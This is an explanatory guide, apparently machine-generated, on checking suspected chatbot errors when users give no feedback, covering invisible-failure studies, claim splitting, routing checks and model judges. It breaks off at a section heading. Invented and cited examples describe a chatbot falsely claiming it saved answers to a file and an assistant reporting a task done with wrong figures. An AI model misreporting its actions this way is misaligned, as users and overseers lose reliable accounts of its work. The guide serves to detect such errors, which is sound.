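# Checking a suspected chatbot error when the user gives no feedback

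## Why a silent conversation does not show whether the answer was right

Reviewers at organisations that run chatbots read some of the conversation logs to find out how often the chatbot gets things wrong. If a user complains that the code crashed, or that a shop closed years ago, the reviewer knows where to look. But most users do not comment on the answers they get, so the reviewer needs evidence from outside the conversation to find out whether a doubtful-looking answer was wrong.

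In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot when Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. The chatbot answers without hedging that it happened in September 1963. The user writes "thanks, that's for my quiz" and leaves. The right year is 1967. Parliament voted for the change in 1963, so the mistake is easy to make and hard to spot.

The user's question and the chatbot's reply together make one *turn*. The whole exchange is a *silent conversation*, meaning the user gives no sign of whether the answer was right or wrong. The user's thanks is not such a sign, because someone who had to ask for the year can't confirm the answer.

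If a chatbot gives 1963 as the year Sweden switched to right-hand traffic and a reviewer half remembers 1967, the reviewer has a *suspicion*, which is a reason to think that a particular turn contains an error before anyone has checked. Settling it takes *ground truth*, the best available answer to whether the turn was wrong, obtained from something other than the chatbot's own word. Asking the chatbot whether it is sure doesn't count. The reviewer takes one statement from the turn and words it so that it can stand alone, such as "Sweden switched to right-hand traffic in 1963". This is a *claim*, and an attempt to settle it is a *check*. The result is a *verdict*, which can be right, wrong or not settled. A verdict of "wrong" on a claim that is right is a *false alarm*.

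Ground truth can come from documents and the web, from tools, or from people. A reviewer can check the Swedish date in an encyclopedia in a minute. Tools suit claims that somebody can compute or look up in a system, for example by running the code the chatbot wrote, redoing the sum or opening the order record. People have to judge whether a translation sounds rude, or whether the reply answered what the user meant to ask. A verdict from a person who follows written instructions is called a *human label*.

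A *model judge*, a language model that grades another model's answer, can also serve as a cheap substitute. Without a document or a tool to consult, it has only what it learned in training, so its grade is closer to a suspicion than to ground truth. This limit applies to the large numbers on silent conversations, because they come from model judges.

### How often failures pass without comment

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, studied 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. WildChat's users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers publish their conversations without their names. Model judges tagged 62,557 of the conversations as failures. Of these failures, 79% were invisible, meaning that the user gave no overt sign that something was wrong. Another 12% were visible, meaning that the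 user objected or showed the problem in some other way, and the remaining 9% mixed the two.

*A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) describes a two-stage process for labelling conversations. First, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each separately read a transcript and tagged it with signs of good or bad quality. The models had developed the tagging scheme over several rounds, with guidance from the two researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 then used the tags to decide whether the conversation contained a failure and, if so, whether it was visible, invisible or mixed.

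One conversation that Potts and Sudhof reprint shows what an invisible failure can look like. The user asks which US city had the most gun murders in 2019, and ChatGPT names Baltimore. In answer to later questions, it says Baltimore had 348 homicides and Chicago had 492, and it names Chicago as the city with the most homicides. The user never objects. The judge marked the first answer as wrong and the conversation as self-contradictory. That is probably right, but the transcript doesn't quite establish it, because the first question was about gun murders and the last was about all homicides, and the same city may not lead in both. Someone would have to look up the gun figures to be certain.

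The 63% failure rate depends heavily on what the judges count as failure, which includes missed goals as well as false statements. In another conversation from the study, a teacher asks for 75 words of directions for a first staff meeting and gets generic advice that is too long. The judges count that as a failure even if nothing in the reply is false. The 63% is therefore not the share of turns or claims that are wrong.

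The first version of the same study shows how much the definition matters. It used a single model as judge, tuned to leave a tag off in uncertain cases, and found failures in 18% of 168,563 conversations. The failure rate more than tripled between versions, while the share of failures that were invisible rose only from 78% to 79%.

The study's WildChat conversations also date from 2023 and 2024, when ChatGPT ran on the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Potts and Sudhof therefore gave 2,000 single-turn prompts to newer models and had the new answers judged. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were invisible, but this was almost inevitable because no user message could follow the new answers.

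In the first version, Claude Opus predicted that 94% of a sample of failures would probably persist with a more capable model. A drop of more than three quarters is hard to reconcile with that prediction, though the comparison is not a clean test because the samples differ.

### How much silence should reassure a reviewer

Of the 86,811 conversations without a visible or mixed failure, 49,368 still failed. A reviewer who knows nothing about a conversation would therefore estimate a 63% chance of failure, and learning that the user showed no sign of trouble would lower that estimate only to 57%.

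In general, if *p* is the share of conversations that fail and *s* is the share of failures that stay silent, the chance that a silent conversation failed is

*ps* / (*ps* + 1 − *p*).

With *p* at 0.63 and *s* at 0.79, the formula gives the 57%. It assumes that nobody complains about a good answer. People sometimes do, which leaves fewer good answers among the silent conversations, so silence is slightly weaker evidence that an answer was right than the formula implies.

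If the failure rate is 10%, nearer to that of the newer models, and 79% of failures are still invisible, the user's silence lowers the chance that the answer failed from 10% to 8%. A reviewer can reasonably worry less about an answer from a better model when the user is silent, but nearly all of the reassurance comes from the model's lower failure rate.

Silence is weak evidence partly because the user sent only one message in 63% of the conversations, which left no room for a complaint. Where the user did write again, 50% of failures were still invisible. If those longer conversations also failed 63% of the time (an assumption that keeps the figures comparable), silence would lower the estimated chance of failure to about 46%, which is still far too high to show that the answer was right.

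What silence indicates also depends on how skilled the user is. In the fluency paper, Potts and Sudhof used a model to sort users by how skilfully they worked with the chatbot, in about 21,000 WildChat conversations up to July 2025. The most fluent users had failures in 64% of their conversations, because they tried harder things, but 59% of those failures were visible and 22% invisible. The least fluent users had failures in 24% of their conversations, and 12% of those were visible and 86% invisible. The same formula gives the last column below.

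| Conversations | Failed | Failed, among those with no visible sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible-failure study, current version | 63% | 57% |
| Invisible-failure study, first version | 18% | 14% |
| Most fluent users | 64% | 28% |
| Least fluent users | 24% | 21% |

Silence is therefore decent evidence that an answer was right if the user is skilled, but almost none if the user is a novice. This contrast is probably somewhat overstated, because the model classified users' fluency from the same transcripts and counted going back to refine an answer as a sign of fluency. So users who pushed back were more likely to be labeled as fluent.

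### Nobody looked anything up

All of these figures rest on labels that nobody checked against outside evidence. For the first version, Potts and Sudhof each read 100 transcripts alongside the model's analysis and found the analysis good, often better than their own reading. They also had Claude Opus review about a thousand failures, and it rated 95% of the labels correct or plausible. These checks measure agreement between readers of the same transcript, so they can't catch a mistake that all the readers share.

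At least one such mistake appears in an example the study uses. A WildChat user asks whether a new employee in Stockholm would be entitled to parental leave. ChatGPT replies that the employee generally would be, and describes the Swedish system. The model judge marks this as a factual error on the grounds that an employee must first work for a minimum period.

Swedish law has no such condition. The *Parental Leave Act* (Government Offices of Sweden, 1995), in an English translation that covers amendments up to 2015, gives every employee who is a parent the right to leave and sets no minimum period of employment. The judge seems to have known an older rule that did set one. SKR, the Swedish association of local authorities and regions, told employers in a circular (2006) that this qualifying period no longer applied to leave starting after 1 July 2006.

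The judge's objection would have been stronger if it had been about the rate of parental pay, which does depend on earlier work, as The Local (2018) explains in its guide for foreigners in Sweden. But two documents were enough to show that ChatGPT was right on the point for which the judge faulted it, so the verdict was a false alarm. One case doesn't show how common such false alarms are, and the labels could also miss errors. The 57% is best taken as an illustration of how little silence changes the odds.

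### When users do comment

A user who writes a second message at least has the chance to object. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) hand-labelled every user message after the first in 34 conversations from WildChat and 74 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a website where people compare anonymous chatbots. In WildChat, 30 of the 34 second messages contained feedback on the previous answer, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onward. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, 43 of the 74 second messages contained feedback, as did 24 of the 25 from the fifth onward.

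In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a model classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat. It labeled 82% neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive.

The two teams defined feedback differently, which probably explains most of the gap. Liu and colleagues count rephrasing the request or asking for something that was missing, as well as saying the answer was wrong. By their definition, "Could you label the y-axis?" is feedback, though it reports no error. Peng and colleagues counted only explicit opinions. In a sample they read by hand, 86% of the neutral messages were new requests unrelated to the previous answer. The hand-labelled set is also tiny, and its LMSYS half came from earlier researchers who had chosen those conversations because they contained feedback. The 17% figure is more useful for finding errors, but it is a share of the follow-up messages users sent, so it excludes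 the many conversations that stop after one answer.

When users do give feedback, it doesn't reliably show whether the answer was right. Liu and colleagues found users praising the chatbot for going along with a jailbreak, an attempt to get around its safety rules. Peng and colleagues found users complaining when the chatbot correctly refused.

Feedback is hard to pick out automatically, too. Given whole conversations, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that the human labellers had marked as feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged were not feedback. When Liu and colleagues trained models on answers rewritten to meet users' complaints, the models improved on a benchmark of short questions but not on one with longer and harder tasks. Complaints can still reveal errors that model judges miss, as *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports.

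Users rarely complain even when something has plainly gone wrong for them. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of selected dialogues sorted by what was wrong with the reply, 11.5% of the cases contain an explicit complaint, while in 39.7% the user tries to repair the situation in some other way. Only 6.8% of the cases concern factual errors. Because the cases were selected, these shares don't show how common these things are in ordinary conversations, but they fit the suspicion that users mostly object to answers that are too long or miss the point, which are faults they can see for themselves.

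### Satisfied, unaware or gone

Users often stay silent because they are satisfied with the answer. But satisfaction depends on what the user needed and believed, so a user can be satisfied with a wrong answer, as the quiz-writer was with the wrong year.

The user may also have stayed silent because they did not notice the error. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer 30 reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. Depending on the group, the assistant argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned whether to trust the assistant. The one that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time, and the one that was always wrong persuaded them 21% of the time.

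When participants did not see the correct answer, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%. Jones and colleagues treat the two rates as no different. The questions were deliberately hard and participants were told not to look anything up, so the percentages won't carry over to ordinary use. But ordinary users are in the same situation, because they ask chatbots about things they don't know and usually nobody shows them the correct answer afterwards.

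A user's silence may be even weaker evidence that an answer was right when the answer looks polished. In Anthropic's *AI fluency index*, users whose conversation with the chatbot Claude produced a finished piece of work, such as a document or a program, were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts than other users, and 3.1 points less likely to ask for the reasoning. These differences are small, but they suggest that users may be less likely to catch errors in work they are about to use.

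The user may also have noticed the error and carried on without mentioning it. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, used 107 ChatGPT dialogues in which the users themselves had marked the replies that dissatisfied them, and tested whether a program could detect this dissatisfaction from the user's next message. The best methods scored about 33% on a measure where random guessing scores 17.8%. Some dissatisfaction therefore shows in the wording, for instance as a sudden curt "SHORTER", but most of it is hard to detect there.

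Other users leave without commenting. Potts and Sudhof call this "the walkaway", and in the first version of the study it applied to 5.9% of failures. The label does little to help a reviewer with a new log, because the judge has to decide that the answer failed before it can call the departure a walkaway. The log looks the same whether the user got the right answer and closed the window or gave up and went to a search engine.

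Fluent users are more likely to speak up, and they do so about faults they can see. Potts and Sudhof found visible failures unusually common in software development, where a crash reveals the error. A wrong date in a quiz produces no such sign, so the conversations that users flagged are a poor sample of those that went wrong.

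## Stating the suspected error and choosing where to check it

Users flag few errors, so most suspicions come from a reviewer or a model judge reading the log. "This looks wrong" is too vague to check, because one reply can make a dozen statements. The reviewer first has to say which statement looks wrong and what finding would prove it wrong. The reviewer then chooses the kind of check for each claim, a step called *routing*.

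In this invented example, a chatbot can write files to the user's folder. The user, who is preparing a talk about saving, asks which central bank is the oldest and what £1,000 at 5% interest grows to in ten years, and wants both answers in a file. The chatbot replies that the oldest central bank is the Bank of England, founded in 1694, and that £1,000 at 5%, compounded yearly, becomes £1,647.01. It adds that the two facts would make a lively opening and that it has saved both in talk-notes.txt. The user writes "great" and leaves. The reviewer thinks something may be wrong with the answer about the bank.

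### Turning a suspicion into claims

The sentence about the bank has two claims, one about the founding year and one about being the oldest. Either could be wrong without the other, so they need to be judged separately. The rest of the reply contains a sum, a piece of advice and a report of something the chatbot did.

Each claim has to make sense to someone who hasn't read the conversation. The reviewer replaces pronouns with names and fills in places and dates from earlier turns. If a user asked about a bakery in Lyon three messages ago and the chatbot now writes "it closes at six on Sundays", the claim should name the bakery, the city and the date of the reply. The date matters because the bakery may have changed its hours since, and the reviewer is checking whether the answer was right when the chatbot gave it.

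A language model can do much of this work. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a program that processes a chatbot's answer sentence by sentence. It first drops sentences with nothing to verify and trims opinion from the others. It then tries to resolve any ambiguity from the context. Finally, it splits what remains into claims that stand alone, with any inferred context in square brackets. Using brackets this way is a good habit for human reviewers too, because it shows which words the chatbot didn't write.

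Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify, a program that splits text into factual claims, on 396 long answers from Microsoft Copilot. Human annotators found a factual claim in 63% of the sentences tested, so more than a third needed no fact-check. Claimify's claims covered 88% of the checkable details, compared with 56% for VeriScore, an earlier program. A reviewer with a particular statement in mind should therefore make sure that it is among the extracted claims.

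Some sentences should produce no claim. The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) lets the model answer "No verifiable claim" or, for sentences that can't be made self-contained, "Cannot be decontextualized". Without these options, a model that has to return a list of claims may invent one.

The reviewer should look for factual claims in opinions and advice before leaving the rest out of the fact-check. "A lively opening" is a matter of taste, but "Take this painkiller, it's safe with your blood thinner" is advice that depends on a checkable claim about two drugs. The rest of the advice may still be bad by professional standards, and a qualified person has to judge that.

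### Deciding beforehand what would count as wrong

Before looking anything up, the reviewer writes down what finding would show the claim to be wrong. Suppose a chatbot said that Sweden switched to right-hand traffic in 1963. The reviewer could write, "The claim is wrong if traffic changed sides in any other year." Without that note, a reviewer who finds that Sweden's parliament voted for the switch in 1963 might mistake the year of the vote for the year of the switch.

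The note should also define what counts as a match. The fact-checking prompt in *JADE* (2026), a method for grading professional reports, tells the model to accept equivalent terms, so "18/8 stainless steel" matches a page that only mentions "304 stainless steel". For figures, the note should set a tolerance. *A Multi-Agent Approach for Claim Verification from Tabular Data Documents* (2026) lets its checking program accept approximate matches "within a reasonable tolerance", which is sensible but too vague to keep a reviewer from being lenient later. A tolerance of one penny, or one unit in the last digit shown, is better.

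When a term has several reasonable meanings, the same program tests each one and records every result. It also returns "not enough info" when the data are missing. *JADE* has no such verdict, and its "no" covers claims that are inaccurate, outdated or impossible to verify, so treating every "no" as an error would mislabel some true statements.

When a suspicion comes with a reason, the reason is also a claim to check. For example, the model judge's objection to ChatGPT's answer on Swedish parental leave can be stated as "Swedish law requires a minimum period of employment before parental leave". Looking that up would have shown at once that the suspicion was a false alarm.

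### What a split can lose

Splitting a statement into separate claims can make it look false when it is true. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." One existing program splits this into several claims, the first of which is only that France has a population of 64.5 million. A reviewer who looks up that figure may find a larger total that includes the overseas departments and mark the claim wrong.

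Losing context causes the same problem. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence about John Smith supporting government regulations in a podcast episode about electric vehicles. Splitting the sentence produces the claim "John Smith supports government regulations". A search might then find that Smith opposes regulating AI or healthcare, which contradicts the claim but not the original sentence.

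Leaving a qualifier out of the claim being checked can also hide an error. In 2023 Google's chatbot Bard stated that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) puts the error at nearly two decades. The telescope had taken pictures of such planets, so the claim would pass the check without the words "very first".

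But adding all possible context makes claims clumsy, and much of it is unnecessary. "The court" in a sentence about halting the 2000 Florida recount can only be the US Supreme Court. Metropolitansky and Larson propose checking the claim with and without the extra context to see whether the verdict changes. When they did this automatically for Claimify's claims, the verdict changed for about 12% of them. Some of those changes are probably noise, because the two versions went through separate searches that could return different pages. Even so, the rate is high for a program that kept the context that matters as well as or better than its rivals.

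### How finely to split

Splitting a long claim into separate assertions can make a single error easier to catch. *CREDENCE* (2026) notes that if the evidence strongly supports two of three assertions but contradicts the third, a model that judges all three together may let the support outweigh the contradiction and pass the whole claim.

In practice, the gains from splitting claims are uneven. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that checking the parts of a claim separately barely changed GPT-4's accuracy, at two to four times the cost. In the *TriQua* experiments, a large model that judged short claims whole scored 86.2 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The three splitting methods scored between 81.1 and 85.9. That test supplied the evidence for each claim, so it could not show whether shorter claims make evidence easier to find. *Think Right, Not More* (2025)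 reports that splitting made checks of numerical claims worse, mainly because some sub-questions led the model to side issues.

In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the mixed results of splitting claims into parts. They split 399 Twitter rumours into 1,169 parts, and annotators marked the passages relevant to each part. Splitting helped significantly when the model was given each part with its own evidence. When all the evidence was repeated after every part, splitting did not help and often hurt. Wrong verdicts on the parts also did more harm than abstentions, so a checker who is unsure about one part should leave it open.

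This suggests that a reviewer should split a claim into parts that need different evidence, and no further. The year the Bank of England was founded and whether it is the oldest central bank need different evidence, because the second depends on the age of other banks. "5%", "compounded yearly" and "after ten years" belong together, because the calculation needs all three.

*CREDENCE* gives a strict rule for combining the parts of a claim again. If any part is refuted, the whole claim is wrong; if none is refuted but at least one is unsettled, the claim is unsettled. Elsewhere the paper describes a majority vote, which would let two right parts outvote a wrong one and bring back the problem that splitting was meant to solve. The strict rule suits a reviewer who wants to know whether a turn contains any error, but it makes long answers fail more often than short ones.

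The choice of unit also changes the error rate. In Akhter and colleagues' data, 20% of whole claims were false, but only 8% of their parts were. One false part can make a whole claim false, which explains some of the gap, though different annotators labelled the claims and the parts. A reported error rate of 8% therefore means little unless the report names the unit.

### A routing table

Once a claim stands alone, its type largely decides where to check it.

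| Type of claim | First source | Fallback | Nothing can settle it when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public fact | A primary or standard reference source, usually on the web | A second, independent source, then a specialist | Good sources conflict, or nobody recorded the fact |
| Content of a cited or uploaded document | The document, at the passage in question | Another copy or an archived version | The upload is gone, or the reviewer has no right to open it |
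| Calculation | A calculator or short script, using the inputs in the conversation | A second method, or someone who knows the formula | An input is missing and different values give different answers |
| Code behaviour | Running the code with the same versions of its packages | The package's documentation, then a programmer | The result depends on data or a machine that only the user has |
| The chatbot's claim to have done something | The record of its actions, together with the file, order or message itself | The system at the other end, such as the mail server | Nobody kept the records, or later changes overwrote them |
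| Professional judgement | A qualified person with written instructions | A second specialist, and published guidelines for the factual parts | Competent specialists disagree, or the case needs facts nobody collected |
| What the user meant | The user's own words in this turn and earlier ones | Several people who say how they would read the request | Two readings remain plausible |

A check of the wrong kind does little to catch an error. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes RewardAgent, a program that picks the better of two answers. A router uses the user's instruction to determine whether to run a fact-checker, a script that tests limits such as length and format, or both. On pairs that differed in how well they followed instructions, removing the script lowered accuracy from 75.5% to 60.4%, while removing the fact-checker lowered it only to 73.6%. On a set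 of chat answers that included factual errors, removing the fact-checker lowered accuracy from 73.1% to 54.0%, while removing the script raised it slightly.

A cited document needs to be checked first for whether it exists and then for whether it supports the statement, as Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) do in *HALLUHARD*. In one of their examples, a chatbot claims that SimpleQA, a set of test questions, covers time-sensitive knowledge. The SimpleQA paper is real, but it requires answers that don't change over time. A reviewer who only confirmed that the paper existed would have accepted the claim. The section on documents and the web covers how to find and weigh such evidence.

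Code also contains claims that a reviewer can check without the user's data. Fan and colleagues look for commands that install nonexistent packages, imports of made-up functions, and calls with made-up arguments. Checking whether the program does what the user wanted is harder and may require files that the log doesn't contain.

### When the chatbot reports its own actions

A chatbot's statement that it has saved a file or sent an email is not evidence that it did so. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that has to track a user's February spending and update a report. The assistant replies only that it has finished. The saved report puts the user's Amazon spending at $1,147, but the account data the assistant retrieved add up to $1,832.48. The figure in the report looks plausible and the action record shows a successful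 lookup, so the reviewer has to compare the report with the retrieved data to find the error.

The program Sauron does this for each requirement of the task. On 2,586 requirements that people had labelled, it scored 0.96, where 1 means catching every unmet requirement without a false alarm. A model judge that read only the assistant's final response scored 0.65. Both used the same recent model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the difference came from Sauron's access to the evidence and how it used that evidence.

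*OpenComputer* (2026) found a similar gap on 120 computer tasks. A program that inspected the application's state after each task matched human annotators' judgments on 113 tasks, while a model judge that used the log of actions and screenshots matched them on 95.

Missing evidence needs more care than Sanayei and colleagues give it. In one of their examples, Sauron rejects a claim that the assistant emailed a report because the cited source can't be found. Any requirement still undecided when the budget runs out also counts as unmet. That is reasonable for training an assistant, which shouldn't earn credit for work nobody can confirm. But a reviewer estimating an error rate needs to separate false claims from unconfirmed ones. If a complete record shows no email being sent, the claim that one was sent is wrong. If the record has gaps, the verdict is "not settled". The later section on tools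 covers how such records fail.

### Errors that only the user could settle

Some of a user's wishes are explicit enough to check. The teacher who asked for 75 words of directions for a first staff meeting received more, which a word count confirms. RewardAgent checks such limits by writing a short script for each one and running it on the reply. The reply to the teacher was also generic, but whether that was a failure depends on what the teacher had in mind. They might have wanted an icebreaker, an agenda or directions to the room.

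Reviewers can help settle whether a reply misread the request. If five reviewers read the request and all expect an agenda, the request was clear, and a reply about icebreakers can fairly be called wrong. Claimify applies a similar standard to ambiguous sentences in the chatbot's answer. It resolves the ambiguity only if a group of readers would probably agree on the meaning. Otherwise, it labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and extracts no claims from it, even if other parts of the sentence are clear.

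If the reviewers split three to two, a majority vote shows which reading is more common but not what this user wanted, and the user may well have been in the minority. Even if all five reviewers share the chatbot's reading, the user may have meant something else. No document or tool contains the answer, so many suspected misunderstandings have to be recorded as "not settled".

Reviewers should record these cases as undecided and give the reason. Counting them as right would distort the error rate by making the chatbot look better at understanding people than anyone has shown it to be, and counting them as wrong would add false alarms. Reviewers can still give a verdict on a narrower claim that they can check, such as "the reply is longer than 75 words" or "the request had two plausible readings and the chatbot did not ask which one applied", although this won't establish whether the user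 got what they wanted.

### A model judge that chooses its own tools

A reviewer with thousands of claims can't choose where to check each one by hand. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) tested a model judge that makes this choice itself. The judge compares two answers to the same request and has to pick the better one.

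The judge model first answers a fixed set of questions about each response. It decides whether the text contains facts that a web search could check, whether it reads like an encyclopedia page, and whether it is a solution to a maths problem or a word count. It also rates, from 0 to 5, how confident it is that a search would help. Finally, it decides whether running code would be useful and whether any arithmetic deserves careful checking.

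The answers determine which of three tools run. The fact-checker splits the text into single facts, makes each one self-contained and compares it with web search results. The code tool writes and runs tests. The maths checker also runs code, but with instructions for checking a solution, because the ordinary code tool did poorly on maths in early trials. The model then reads both answers and the tools' findings and chooses one answer. If no tool fits, the system falls back to a plain model judge. If a tool fits only one of the two answers, the system picks at random between the plain judge and the tools.

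For the factual test, Findeis and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write two long answers to each of 100 questions, then put one to three errors, such as a wrong name or date, into one of them by hand. For code, they paired correct solutions to 310 competition problems with failed attempts by GPT-4. RewardMATH is an existing set of maths problems. The table gives the share of pairs in which the judge picked the right answer, so guessing would score 50%. The "simple" judge is GPT-4o asked only to pick the better text, while the "strong" one is GPT-4o given long instructions and made to write its own answer first.

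| Test | Judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | Simple | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers | Strong | 78% | 80% |
| Hard code | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31% | 71% |
| Hard code | Strong | 38% | 72% |
| RewardMATH | Simple | 75% | 93% |
| RewardMATH | Strong | 88% | 93% |

On the factual answers, better instructions alone raised the judge's score from 63% to 78%, which is most of the improvement the tools gave. A better prompt is therefore worth trying before adding a search tool. The two figures with tools are close because they come from the same tool runs and differ only in which judge was used as a fallback.

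The tools helped most with code. Without them, every judge preferred the failed programs and so did worse than guessing. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the judges may have favoured text resembling their own output, since GPT-4 had written the failures. Running the code removed this preference. On easy coding tasks, however, where GPT-4-class judges without tools were already above 97% accuracy, the tools lowered accuracy by up to 9 points.

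In maths, the tools helped on RewardMATH, but on 116 harder problems from GSM8k, the judge with tools scored only about 56% and the strong judge without tools did better. This test was hard by design, because GPT-4o was the judge and had failed to solve these problems itself. Two of the 116 reference answers were wrong, too few to change the overall result.

Three human annotators also judged the factual pairs. When they chose an answer, they were right 76.83% of the time, slightly less often than the judge with tools. But they were not experts, and they called 18% of the pairs a tie. If ties count as misses, they found the right answer in about 63% of cases. Human labels are not automatically the better choice for long factual answers, where a single wrong date is easy to overlook.

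The routing mostly worked. On the three target tests, the system fell back to the plain judge in at most 2.2% of cases. On general chat and safety questions, where the tools help little, it fell back in 73.9% of cases and lost at most about 2 points of accuracy. Findeis and colleagues read 30 of the cases where the system used tools and still chose wrongly. In 9, it had picked an unsuitable tool, for instance by fact-checking two replies to a dangerous request when the right choice was the reply that refused. In 18, the judge was wrong both with and without tools.

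The opening questions seem to matter as much as the tools. When Findeis and colleagues gave GPT-4o a search tool and a code tool without the rest of the system, accuracy did not noticeably improve, and the model often did not give its choice in a usable form.

These models are all old now, and the main judges ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. Current models know more and handle tools better, so the percentages won't apply to them. The judges' task also differs from a reviewer's. They picked the better of two answers, which is easier when one contains planted errors, while a log usually contains only one answer.

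### Newer tests of routing

*Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (Yang, 2026) comes closer to a reviewer's task because the model judges single claims and may answer "uncertain". The test has 95 claims from fields such as history, medicine and mathematics. GPT-5.4 could choose between web search, two scholarly search engines and running code, with instructions on which tool suits which claim.

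The routed system got 91.6% of the claims right, while the same model with web search alone got 97.9%. Both gave two wrong verdicts, but the routed system also left six claims undecided. Routing therefore did not help here. However, the claims were easy for GPT-5.4, which made only three mistakes even without tools, so routing could hardly have improved the results. None of the claims concerned a private document or an action by a chatbot, where web search would have been no use.

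In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used about 26,000 examples to train a judge to decide when running code helps. It beat judges that reason only in text by up to 7.7%. The researchers still set part of the rule for when to use tools, because they gave full reward on safety and general helpfulness questions only if the judge used none.

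Sauron routes at a finer level, by the evidence each claim needs. It compares exact values mechanically with the stored record. Claims that need interpretation, such as whether a report attributes overspending to one-off purchases, go to a separate model that sees only the claim and the cited passage. This separation is worth copying, because reading the whole investigation would show the checker which verdict to expect. Sauron outperforms rival programs, but it also differs from them in other ways, so its lead doesn't show how much the separation helps.

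The evidence for automatic routing is strongest where a tool can do something the model can't, such as running difficult code or opening a record. For well-known public facts, a strong model with a search tool may not need a router.

### Routing the turn about the bank

The savings talk needs most of the routing table in one short reply. Suppose the reviewer has the complete record of the assistant's actions, including the text it wrote to the file.

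| Claim | Wrong if | Source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Bank of England dates from 1694 | Standard histories give another year | Reference work | Right |
| The Bank of England is the world's oldest central bank | Another existing central bank is older | Reference work | Wrong: Sweden's Riksbank dates from 1668 |
| £1,000 at 5% a year, compounded yearly, becomes £1,647.01 after ten years | The result differs by more than a penny | Calculator | Wrong: it becomes £1,628.89 |
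| The chatbot saved both answers in talk-notes.txt | The record has no successful save, or the text lacks an answer | Action record and saved text | Wrong: the text contains only the sum |
| The user wanted yearly compounding | The user's words specify another interval | The conversation | Not settled |

The reviewer suspected an error in the sentence about the bank, and half of that sentence was correct. The reviewer found the two other errors only by listing every claim in the reply.

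With yearly compounding, the total is 1,000 × 1.05¹⁰, or £1,628.89. The chatbot's figure matches the total for monthly compounding, 1,000 × (1 + 0.05/12)¹²⁰, or £1,647.01. If the split had left out "compounded yearly", a reviewer who assumed monthly compounding would have got the same figure as the chatbot and passed the claim.

The claim about the file also had to be split, because the assistant did save a file but left out the bank. If nobody had kept the record and the user had since emptied the folder, this claim would have ended as "not settled". Findeis and colleagues' system would probably have missed the error. Its questions would have triggered the fact-checker and the maths checker, but it has no tool for opening a user's folder, and its fact-checker is instructed to ignore anything a web search can't verify.

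It is still unclear what the user meant by "5% interest". They didn't say how often interest is paid, and their "great" is consistent with either monthly or yearly payments. If the account in their talk pays interest monthly, £1,647.01 is the figure they needed and only the chatbot's label for it is wrong. If it pays yearly, the figure their audience hears will be £18.12 too high.

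## Checking against documents and the web

A search-based check starts with a claim that can be understood on its own and a note of what would prove it wrong. The reviewer writes a query, collects sources and compares the relevant passage with the claim. The verdict is "right" if the sources support the claim, "wrong" if they contradict it and "not settled" if they leave it open. An automatic fact-checker follows the same steps.

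If a reviewer checks the quiz-writer's claim, "Sweden switched to right-hand traffic in 1963", with a query that repeats it, such as "Sweden right-hand traffic 1963", the search will favour pages about that year's parliamentary vote. "When did Sweden start driving on the right" doesn't presuppose an answer, but the results may still show only a line like "in 1963 parliament approved the change to right-hand traffic". The reviewer has to open the page to find that the switch happened in September 1967 and the claim is wrong.

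Some claims can only be checked by combining several passages. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) gives the made-up claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. One passage says that Mira founded Acme, another that Mira was born in Alder, and a third that Alder is a city in France. The third passage mentions neither Acme nor its founder, so a search for the original claim can easily miss it, leaving the reviewer with two relevant passages but no grounds for a verdict.

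*SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) defines three possible outcomes when checking an answer against evidence. The evidence supports the answer if the answer's central content follows from it, and refutes the answer if it contradicts at least one central claim. Otherwise the evidence is insufficient, for example because a link is missing or a conflict between sources is unresolved. On a test built from questions that need several facts, a program that judged each passage separately and averaged the results scored 0.65 out of 1, while programs that considered the passages together scored about 0.9. However, the programs that scored about 0.9 had trained on examples of the same kind, and *SURE-RAG* did much worse than GPT-4o on a different test of made-up answers. The results are therefore better evidence for reading passages together than for using this particular program.

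### Why "no support found" does not mean "false"

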